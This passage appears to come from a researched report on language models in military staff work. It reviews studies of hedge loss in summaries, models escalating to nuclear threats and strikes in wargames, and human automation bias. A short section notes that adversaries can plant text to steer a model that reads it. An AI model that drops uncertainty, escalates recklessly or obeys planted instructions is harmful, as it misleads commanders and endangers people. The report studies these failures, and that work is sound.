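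The nearest civilian equivalent is the situation report that aid organisations publish during a disaster. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 121 professional reports on five disasters with 261 that two DeepSeek models wrote from Twitter posts. Kumar derived 15 topics, such as casualties, access and shelter, from professional reports and had other AI models grade how fully each report covered them. On Cyclone Idai in 2019, reports from the best machine set-up scored 0.827 out of 1 with one grader and the professional reports scored 0.821, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professional reports scored higher with the other three graders.

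The machine reports did much worse on figures. For the three storms with the most data, they contained only 5 to 11% of the numbers in official reports of the same day. Most of the official numbers had never appeared in the posts, so a better model could not have found them there. A report could therefore be largely faithful to the posts and still describe the disaster poorly. Of the figures the models gave, 85 to 90% also appeared in the posts, and 24 of the 25 matches that Kumar checked by hand were genuine, so the models did not usually make numbers up.

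The machine reports also included their date, issuing organisation and authority less often than professional ones, in every combination of disaster and grader. Military messages normally carry a sender and a time, so a model that summarises them should do better than one that summarises tweets. A staff that relies on social media because its own reports are late would face the same limit as Kumar's models, and its summary could have text under every heading but lack important numbers.

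### How "may" becomes "is"

Models often drop hedges when they rewrite text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models reword single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one case, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as one of several possible explanations for a finding on a chest image, and the model's version attributed the finding to that disease. The intelligence equivalent would be a model changing an analyst's "shape under netting, possibly a launcher" to "launcher".

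A sixth model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each pair of texts without being told which was the original. It judged whether one expressed more certainty. This is a rough measure, because people often disagree on such pairs, but the model matched the average opinion of 129 human judges better than a typical judge did. The share of sentences that changed in certainty was:

- 38 to 64% when the models paraphrased scientific findings;
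- 44 to 75% when they rewrote the findings as newspaper text;
- 24 to 38% when they paraphrased radiology sentences;
- 13 to 27% when they simplified radiology sentences for a patient.

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it, though GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on science and Llama 3.3 lowered certainty more often on radiology. The problem persisted in larger models. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings it rewrote as news, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two were nearly equal on radiology.

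The radiology results are probably a better guide to intelligence than the news results. Like an intercept, a sentence in a radiology report is a specialist's cautious reading of one case, which the model cannot have learned about in training. The news rates may be higher partly because newspapers favour confident language. The radiology rates could still be too high or too low for intelligence reports, which have their own conventions and use hedges for different reasons.

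The rates for whole documents were lower. Certainty changed in 2 to 5% of the sentences that Belem and colleagues could match between a full radiology report and the model's version, which would be one or two in a summary of forty claims. For research abstracts the figure was 15 to 25%. Nobody has checked the method for whole documents against human judgement as thoroughly as the one for sentences, and it doesn't count hedged claims that the model leaves out altogether.

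A military report is often rewritten several times as it moves from company to battalion, brigade and division. Belem and colleagues imitated such a chain by having a model paraphrase its own output five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of radiology sentences sound more certain after the first rewrite and 40% after the fifth. On scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. If each headquarters summarises the summary from below, the top one may read the version that is most confident and furthest from the original.

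Two obvious remedies work badly. Setting the temperature to zero, which a staff might do to get repeatable answers, raised the distortion by 9 to 20%. Telling the models to keep the original meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve certainty reduced the share of altered scientific findings from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. The remaining changes strengthened findings about as often as they weakened them, which removes the overall bias, but an officer who depends on one particular sentence could still be misled.

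Summaries can also state a claim more broadly than the evidence supports. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in model summaries as in human ones. In a headquarters, a model might summarise a report of two captured trucks with empty fuel tanks as "the enemy is short of fuel". The ten models are now old, but Belem and colleagues found a related fault in the newer ones they tested.

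### Hearsay in a stored note

A hedge can also disappear when information passes from one conversation to another, because some AI tools extract what look like facts and store them for later use. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two such products in a fictional office where an agent decides who may use which files. A cautious remark that a colleague had been promoted became a flat statement of her access rights, and the agent acted on it. A comparison tool that stored the original words kept the hedge.

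Both products updated the record when somebody corrected the remark in the same conversation. But if the colleague lost her rights later and nobody entered the change, the old statement stayed in the store with nothing to show its age. An agent that keeps notes on the enemy reserve could fail in the same way when the reserve moves between two shifts.

Kwon also gave five models the same false claim in different wordings. Most models responded in much the same way whether the claim was stated flatly, attributed to a user or backed by a citation to an official record. Words such as "probably" made the models far more cautious, but most of them treated "reportedly" like a flat statement. This is a problem in intelligence work, where "reportedly" often means that nobody has confirmed the claim. The scenarios are small and artificial and the models are not the latest, so the tests are good evidence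 that this failure occurs, but not of how often it would occur in a headquarters.

### What a model means by "likely"

A summary that keeps every hedge can still mislead if the model and the reader understand the words differently. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to eleven expressions and compared the answers with an average from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and mostly gave similar numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The figure for people is an average of split readings, some close to zero and others close to 50%. "Possible" is not in the ICD 203 table, and a summary that uses it leaves the probability unclear.

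The models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities than people did. If a model calls an attack "unlikely", a reader may therefore assume a lower probability than the model gives that word. Earlier models differed more from people on some words. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) found in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* that GPT-4's typical reading of "likely" differed from people's by 15 percentage points.

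Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model was consistent. They gave it a probability, asked for a matching word, and in a separate request asked what probability that word represents. The second probability differed from the original by an average of 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. For Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, the average difference was 27 points, which is worse than answering 50% every time. GPT-5.5's error is small compared with the 25-point range for "likely", but larger than the whole range for "almost certain".

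Models seem worse at expressing confidence than likelihood. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions and had them choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. A model lost points if its choices contradicted one another, for instance if it used "likely" for a lower probability than one it had elsewhere described as "unlikely". The models generally repeated their choices when asked again, but those choices often contradicted one another, more so for certainty than for likelihood. Giving the models the exact figures did not fix this. Seven of the nine models were open-weight, most of them small. The task also based certainty on the amount of data, whereas an analyst's confidence depends on the quality of the sources as well.

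ICD 203 avoids part of the problem by assigning a fixed range to each probability term, but a model will follow these ranges only if its training or prompt leads it to, and readers can apply them only if they remember the table. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested 1,202 people and found that they kept closer to a standard scale when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. Writing "likely (55–80%)" in a summary is therefore safer than writing "likely" alone.

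### Missing reports and cut-off inputs

Omissions add up in a long file. If a model keeps 99% of the 300 important points in a file, it still omits three, and one of them could be a warning about mines on the near bank of a river.

Some omissions happen before the model begins to write. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and surrounding software may cut a long file to fit. This happened in Kumar's evaluation, where the software passed only the first 20,000 characters of each report to the AI graders. Of the 100 professional reports on the three main storms, 56 were longer than that, and the graders marked the professionals down for text that the software had cut. When Kumar had twelve of the long reports graded in full, their average score rose by 0.056, about nine times the machine's apparent lead on Cyclone Idai.

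Current models accept far longer inputs than those of 2024, so there is less need to cut the input to fit. But an officer still can't tell from a fluent summary whether the model received all 300 reports or only the first 200. For the officer to know, the operator would have to list which reports went in and what the software left out.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 broadcasters judge about 3,000 answers to news questions by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20%. The assistants had to find their own sources on the open web, so error rates are probably lower when a model summarises reports that staff have already selected. The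 findings are more relevant to an officer who asks a chatbot what is happening in a port or a foreign capital.

### Images

Many current models read images as well as text, so an officer can get a written description of a satellite photograph without an image analyst. The model recognises the objects and describes them in one step, so there is no analyst's note to check for a "possibly" that the description left out. A classifier usually attaches a confidence score to each label, but a sentence such as "30 tanks stand under the trees" has none. The model also needs to know when the photograph was taken, but the time is often stored in a separate data field, which the software may not pass on.

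Adding a satellite image did not raise COA-GPT's initial scores, though that test used an old model on a planning task. Kumar, Belem and colleagues tested only text, so their error rates do not measure performance on reconnaissance images.

### False and planted material

An enemy who knows that a headquarters collects local news and social media can plant stories in those sources, as armies have long done to deceive human analysts. For this reason, ICD 203 lists possible deception among the factors analysts should describe. A model that condenses 200 posts into one paragraph removes many of the signs that might warn an analyst, such as a new account, identical phrases or an odd posting time. If several sites copy the planted story, the summary may present the copies as independent confirmation.

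The enemy can also write text to influence the model, since a model receives documents and instructions in the same stream of text and may confuse the two. Keeping every hedge doesn't protect against this because, as Kwon points out, an attacker can write a confident lie. In Kwon's tests, a second, trustworthy source let the agent reach the right decision, but a headquarters gets that benefit only if the second source doesn't depend on the first.

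### The Marines in the Pacific

The first argument for using models is the amount of material, since a small intelligence section cannot read the press of a whole region in several languages. The 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit faced this problem during 2024, when about 2,500 of its members sailed through the Pacific on three ships and trained off South Korea, the Philippines, India and Indonesia. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, which relays an article from MIT Technology Review, reports that the unit's intelligence staff used generative AI for the first time to sort foreign information and alert their superiors to local threats.

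The tool came from Vannevar Labs, a defence technology company. Captain Kristin Enzenauer used it to find mentions of the unit in foreign media and to translate and summarise them. She says in a DefenseScoop article, which Vannevar Labs (2025) quotes on its website, that commanders received such a summary "probably biweekly". According to Inside Telecom, she told reporters that the old method took far more time. Captain Will Lowdon used the same system to help draft daily intelligence reports, and said that "we still need to validate the sources".

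The officers' accounts are good evidence that the tool saved work, but they include no error rate, no comparison with human-written summaries and no figure for how long validation took. The two uses also carry different risks. A mistake in a fortnightly summary of press opinion will usually do little harm before somebody corrects it, whereas a daily intelligence report may influence where a unit goes next.

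Reports written by people are imperfect too. Professional reports on Kumar's three main storms scored between 0.71 and 0.85, short of 1. When Belem and colleagues applied their measure to science news written by people, they found a change in certainty in 24% of cases, compared with 44 to 75% for models rewriting the same findings. The comparison is loose because the journalists had other information and aims, but the models did worse on this point. Models can, however, cover material that staff would otherwise never read. The file on the northern ford contains only three short reports, which an officer can read in a minute, so a summary would add little.

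## Do models recommend escalation more readily than people do?

An officer with an accurate summary of the file on the northern ford may ask a model how to deal with the enemy. Suppose enemy artillery is shelling the ford from just inside a neutral country, and the model recommends a missile strike on the guns. The advice passes every check against the file, because the position is correct, the missiles have the range and the strike would destroy the guns. But the strike could also bring the neutral country into the war, which would be escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Whether that happens depends on how the neutral country's government reacts, which the file does not record.

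Reasonable commanders could disagree about whether a strike is acceptable, so researchers have no answer key for judging a model's advice. Instead, they use wargames in which they describe a crisis, offer a list of actions and count how often a model picks the forceful ones. A comparison with people requires people to play the same game, and only one of the main studies included them. Its now-old models were more aggressive than experts on some choices and more cautious on others. Later studies compare newer models only with each other, and the results vary greatly with the model, the crisis and the wording.

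### Eight countries run by one model

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a language model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The countries had colours for names and goals loosely based on those of real states. Each day had three steps:

1. Each copy wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning and chose up to three actions, plus any number of messages. The list of 27 actions ran from trade talks to a full nuclear attack.
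2. A separate model, GPT-3.5, summarised the consequences.
3. Software passed the actions and consequences on to the countries, and the next day began.

The researchers then scored de-escalation at −2 points, status-quo actions at 0, posturing at 4, non-violent escalation at 12, violent escalation at 28 and nuclear escalation at 60. They did not show the models these scores. The five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual post-training. Each model played ten games from a neutral start, ten after an invasion and ten after a cyberattack.

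All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average daily escalation score per country rose from about 10 to 26. In some games the score rose by more than half in a single day, with no predictable pattern. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per game in the neutral scenario and GPT-4-Base about 20, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none in any scenario. In one game GPT-3.5, playing Red, ordered a full nuclear attack on Purple and gave Purple's new nuclear weapons as the reason.

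The scores can make the models look more violent than they were. The published counts imply that non-violent, violent and nuclear escalation together produced about half of GPT-3.5's score in the neutral scenario, and about 40% of GPT-4's. The rest came from posturing, which scored 4 points per action, so three threatening gestures in a day added as much to a country's score as one non-violent escalatory step.

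Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and its results are now mostly of historical interest. They suggest that models may escalate because the academic literature in their training data is mostly about how conflicts escalate, but the study didn't test this. They also note that people tend to be more cautious in similar games, but no people played this one, so the comparison is indirect.

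### Experts and models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. In the fictional crisis, many Chinese militia boats confront an American carrier group near Taiwan. In the first move, each team advised the president on when US forces could fire and how they could use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, each team planned what to do after the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the militia.

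GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played 80 games each with the same briefing. In each game, one model wrote the whole discussion and the decisions of a six-person team. The researchers compared how often people and models chose each of the 21 possible actions. They found no significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the test could have missed small differences, so these counts may overstate the agreement.

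On the remaining actions, the models were sometimes more cautious than the experts and sometimes more aggressive. All three were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the new weapon select targets automatically, which the researchers consider a route to escalation. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on more actions than the other two models did, but it was also more likely than they were to fire at the Chinese boats. A model can therefore be close to experts on average and still differ from them on a decision that could start a war.

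The results also depended on whether the models first wrote out a team discussion. All three were more aggressive when they did, measured by the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. The discussion brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, which implies that they had been milder than the experts when they answered directly. It made GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts. Later papers sometimes simplify this result, for example by reporting that the models were significantly more aggressive than people.

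Telling the models to avoid escalation did not reliably prevent it. The researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. With these priorities added, GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese boats more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o less often chose to hold fire unless fired upon. The first two priorities may have outweighed the third.

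The simulated discussions were also poor, because the players rarely disagreed even when the prompt told them to. Describing all the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their decisions. A staff that had asked one of these models to play a reckless enemy commander might have received much the same moves as if it had asked for a cautious one.

### Differences between models and between countries

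*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and Scale AI, uses multiple-choice questions because wargames are slow to set up and hard to repeat for each new model. The researchers wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, then varied the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions. Some escalation questions offer a choice between force and no force, and others add a middle option such as a show of force or a cyber operation.

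Of the seven models in the benchmark study, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The benchmark has no correct answers or human responses to compare against, so it can rank models by how forceful their advice is but cannot establish whether any is too forceful.

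Jensen and colleagues' 2026 nuclear benchmark tests eight newer models on 76 escalation scenarios with five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% (ERNIE 4.5) to 23% (GLM-4.7) of responses, and nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose nuclear use most often but also chose no escalation most often, in 58% of responses, a pattern that a single average would hide.

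The country being advised mattered here too. Averaged over the models, the nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. The earlier benchmark, by contrast, found more forceful advice for the United States than for China or Russia. The two results are compatible because the benchmark covered escalation in general, while this test covered nuclear options and used different models.

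Jensen and colleagues avoid calling the gap between countries a bias, because states have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a good adviser would take this into account. The researchers read a sample of the answers written for China, and a quarter mentioned the country's policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

Wording had a smaller effect. When the prompt also stated that the country's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, the share of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. It did not change significantly for the other five models.

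### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how models behave when a crisis gets worse over many turns, which a single question can't show. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other or against copies of themselves. Each model led one of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

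The actions formed a ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for nuclear attacks on the enemy's capital and population centres. A limited nuclear strike on a military target was 450, and a threat to destroy major cities was 850. The models saw the descriptions but not the numbers. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

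| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached 450 or higher | Reached 850 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% |

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached 450 or higher on the escalation ladder. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the ladder ranks some threats above a limited strike, so a side could pass 450 without firing a nuclear weapon. No model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

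GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. It reached 450 in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game with a deadline, it was restrained for most of the game, then chose several tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19 of 20, describing them as "strictly limited to military targets". An officer who read only this description might have thought the plan was moderate.

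A side reached full strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulates accidents. At nuclear levels, the rule had a 5 to 15% chance of moving an action one to three steps up the escalation ladder. It raised GPT-5.2's tactical strikes on turn 19 of one game and, in another game, its final warning before a strategic attack.

### Do the games measure the model or the rules?

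Nuclear use was rare in the nuclear benchmark while the nuclear level was common in Payne's games, partly because the benchmark counts single answers and Payne counts whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions each. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of 31-decision games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules and the scenarios. A different model can't explain it, because GPT-5.2 took part in both.

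In Payne's games, the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and territory decided who won. Making concessions was therefore bad play, so the absence of concessions is weak evidence about how a model would advise a real government. Some scenarios also pushed the players towards nuclear weapons. In the one where Gemini chose strategic war, the briefing stated that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success "requires decisive nuclear action".

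That scenario also had a deadline, and Payne concedes that the design cannot fully separate the effects of deadlines and scenarios. The best evidence for a separate deadline effect comes from a contest over mineral deposits. Its briefing set a limit of 15 turns and didn't mention nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 still reached between 450 and 725. There were only a few games of each kind, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

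Another objection is that the models may treat the crisis as fiction and write what would suit a Cold War thriller. Researchers have tried to test or limit this in different ways:

- Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.
- Lamparth and colleagues did the reverse and stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing. The results did not change significantly.
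- Payne had the models play both sides and found that they behaved very differently from one another with the same briefing.

These checks are useful but not conclusive. The role-play test used two old models. Payne's comparison is good evidence that the models differ, but the shared briefing could have made all of them more aggressive. For example, it described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and Gemini then wrote that it was using its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. Payne treats this as a sign of strategic self-awareness, but the model may have been following its character description.

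Fixed lists of options can also force a choice the model would not otherwise make. To test this, Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their questions with "None of the above" added and asked models that chose it to recommend something else. Models chose it in 19% of answers on escalation and 39% on the other subjects. The two experts who had written the scenarios reviewed all 40 of the resulting recommendations. For 28 of these, at least one expert matched the recommendation to the option that the same model usually chose. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative than the model's usual choice and four were more forceful. The fixed list therefore seems to distort the results somewhat, but not enough to explain them.

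The lack of a human baseline is harder to fix. Nobody has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, so there is no historical rate to compare with the models' rates. Payne considers the models' rates remarkably high by historical standards, but also suggests that the record may be too short to show how leaders would behave under enough pressure. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers because experts disagree so much that the sample would have had to be large and varied. The study by Lamparth and colleagues had human players, but its military options went no further than conventional strikes or an invasion. None of these studies can establish whether models choose nuclear weapons more readily than people would in the same game.

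No armed force is known to let a language model make such decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use, and neither these researchers nor Payne proposes removing that control. The studies are still relevant because a model that drafts the assessment or the list of options can influence a decision without making it. Its tendency to recommend threats may affect what a commander considers normal.

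### Can a better prompt prevent escalation?

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, by two researchers affiliated with the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that calls to restrict these models are premature. It reran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral-7B, which had little safety training. Besides lowering the temperature, the researchers changed the prompt in three ways, with ten games for each:

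- a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the average score by 8%;
- an instruction to think about balancing the country's objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions reduced it by 28%;
- an instruction to think about strategies for de-escalation reduced it by 57%.

With the last instruction, no country used nuclear weapons in any of the ten games, but ten games are too few to rule it out. If nuclear use happened in a quarter of all such games, a run of ten without it would still occur about 6% of the time. The study also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well for avoiding escalation.

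*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes the opposite position. It states that no method exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. It also points out that experiments have concentrated on nuclear weapons, and says that similar results with biological or chemical weapons would not be surprising. The two positions are partly compatible, because a prompt can reduce escalation on average without guaranteeing anything about the worst case. A lower average is useful to a staff that wants fewer needlessly aggressive drafts, but it would not be enough to let a model act without approval.

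### What this means for an officer who asks for options

The studies give an officer at the river good reason to question how much force a model recommends, even when its facts are right. But they do not show that a model will recommend a reckless crossing, because nearly all their scenarios concern national leaders. The Air Force and Army trials of tactical courses of action scored whether the plans would work and did not measure escalation. None of the studies tested the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

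A military staff also can't pick a safe model from one ranking. Claude models were among the least escalatory in both CSIS benchmarks, but in Payne's games Claude Sonnet 4 threatened strategic nuclear strikes more often than the other models. Both the model versions and the tasks differed, so a headquarters would learn more from testing the exact system it uses on problems like its own.

The brigade's order sets a two-day deadline, a detail of the kind that may have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. The officer can ask about the guns once with the deadline and once without it. If the model recommends a strike only when the deadline is included, time pressure may be driving the advice, and the officer can judge whether two days justify the risk. The officer should repeat each version several times, because open-ended crisis advice also varied between identical runs in the experiment by Shrivastava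 and colleagues.

It also helps to state the political limits explicitly, such as that no weapon may land in the neutral country without the commander's approval. Someone still has to read the result, as GPT-3.5's response to the president's priorities shows. A specific prohibition is easier to check than a general wish to avoid escalation, because the target list shows whether the plan breaks it.

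The officer should also let the model suggest options that aren't on a list. When Jensen and colleagues let models write their own recommendations, the models often combined options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy with force as a fallback. For the guns across the border, this could mean demanding that the neutral government remove them by a set hour while keeping the missiles ready. An officer who asks only whether to strike now or accept the shelling may miss that option.

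## Do the people who check the output catch its errors?

Armed forces rely on a person to check or approve a model's output before anyone acts on it. How many errors that person catches depends heavily on the task, the time available and what they already know. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) estimates that cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed about 8% of the wrong suggestions an AI gave them. In an experiment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), volunteers who asked a chatbot about logic puzzles followed about 80% of its wrong answers.

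### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output. For example, an officer might approve a model's plan that has the tanks at the ford by 04:00, although the route table shows they will arrive at 05:00. It can also lead to errors of omission, such as not looking for mines because the model's summary mentions none.

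The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. An officer who ignores a model's correct warning about a weak bridge can lose as many tanks as one who accepts an invented load limit. As a military example, Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on its own wrong judgement instead.

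The best-known military case of people failing to catch such errors dates from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that identifies friendly aircraft. They write that an error in an automated decision aid led to further human and machine failures, and that the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

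The Patriot doesn't run on a language model, and its crews have to decide much faster than a planning staff, but the problem of the default applies to planning too. If a headquarters treats a model's output as approved unless somebody objects, even an alert officer may never get the time or the authority to object. Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute errors to the organisation, not to an individual operator's bias, when its procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

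### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or the enemy's.

1. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.
2. In ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.
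3. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.
4. The participants kept their first answer or changed it.

The researchers also rated each person's background in AI based on their knowledge, familiarity and experience. According to their statistical model, people with the least background changed their answer in 20% of the rounds with an AI adviser, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that they learn its limits as they gain more knowledge.

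The rise and fall is plausible, but the rate includes changes from wrong answers to right ones, so a lower rate isn't necessarily better. There were also few people at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The survey took place in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the public has used AI much more since.

Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers in 18% of the rounds with an AI adviser, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The rate was about 3.5 percentage points higher in the harder rounds, which gave participants less time and hid more of the aircraft. Some of this reliance was sensible, because participants who couldn't see the tail had good reason to consider advice that might have been based on a fuller view.

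In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They describe the work as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds with an AI adviser and the civilians in 9.0%. The advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. When it was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views on AI.

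Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the difference but acknowledge that they did not test this. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely more than they would have by guessing. The adjustment for practice scores may not fully remove the effect of such a large gap in skill.

Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of the rounds. This is a poor measure of algorithm aversion because, judging by the totals, it seems to include people who had nothing to change, since their first answer already agreed with the advice.

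The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. Trusting a tested adviser more is normally sensible, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. A vendor's assurance about testing could therefore make officers rely on a tool more, even if the testing was poor.

### "Cognitive surrender"

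Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, studied people who could ask a chatbot for help. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants, including a small online group that repeated the first experiment. Each person answered seven puzzles, each of which had an obvious but wrong answer. For example, if a truck and its trailer together weigh 11 tonnes, and the truck weighs 10 tonnes more than the trailer, how much does the trailer weigh? Many people would say 1 tonne, but the correct answer is half a tonne.

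The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, each with a short explanation. Participants could ignore it, question it or copy its answer. In the first experiment, they consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

| Condition in the first experiment | Puzzles answered correctly |
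|---|---|
| No chatbot | 46% |
| Chatbot with the right answer | 71% |
| Chatbot with a wrong answer | 32% |

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, with an average confidence of 77% compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's judgement as one's own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person hands over one step but still does the reasoning.

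The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 47% to 33% with the time limit. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). Shaw and Nave's combined analysis suggests that the limit instead made it harder for people who rejected a wrong answer to find the right one.

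Paying people for correct answers and telling them immediately whether they were right helped more. In the third experiment, this raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%. A headquarters can reward careful checking, but it can rarely give feedback so quickly; for example, staff may not learn that a crossing time was wrong until the tanks arrive late.

These results are good evidence that a confident wrong answer can leave people worse off than no answer, but weaker evidence about what the participants were thinking. Trusting GPT-4o was not unreasonable, because it would normally be useful on such puzzles and nobody had told the participants to expect deliberately wrong answers. Their higher confidence suggests that most of them did not notice the errors. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that users relied on the AI even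 when they knew it was wrong, but Shaw and Nave did not find this.

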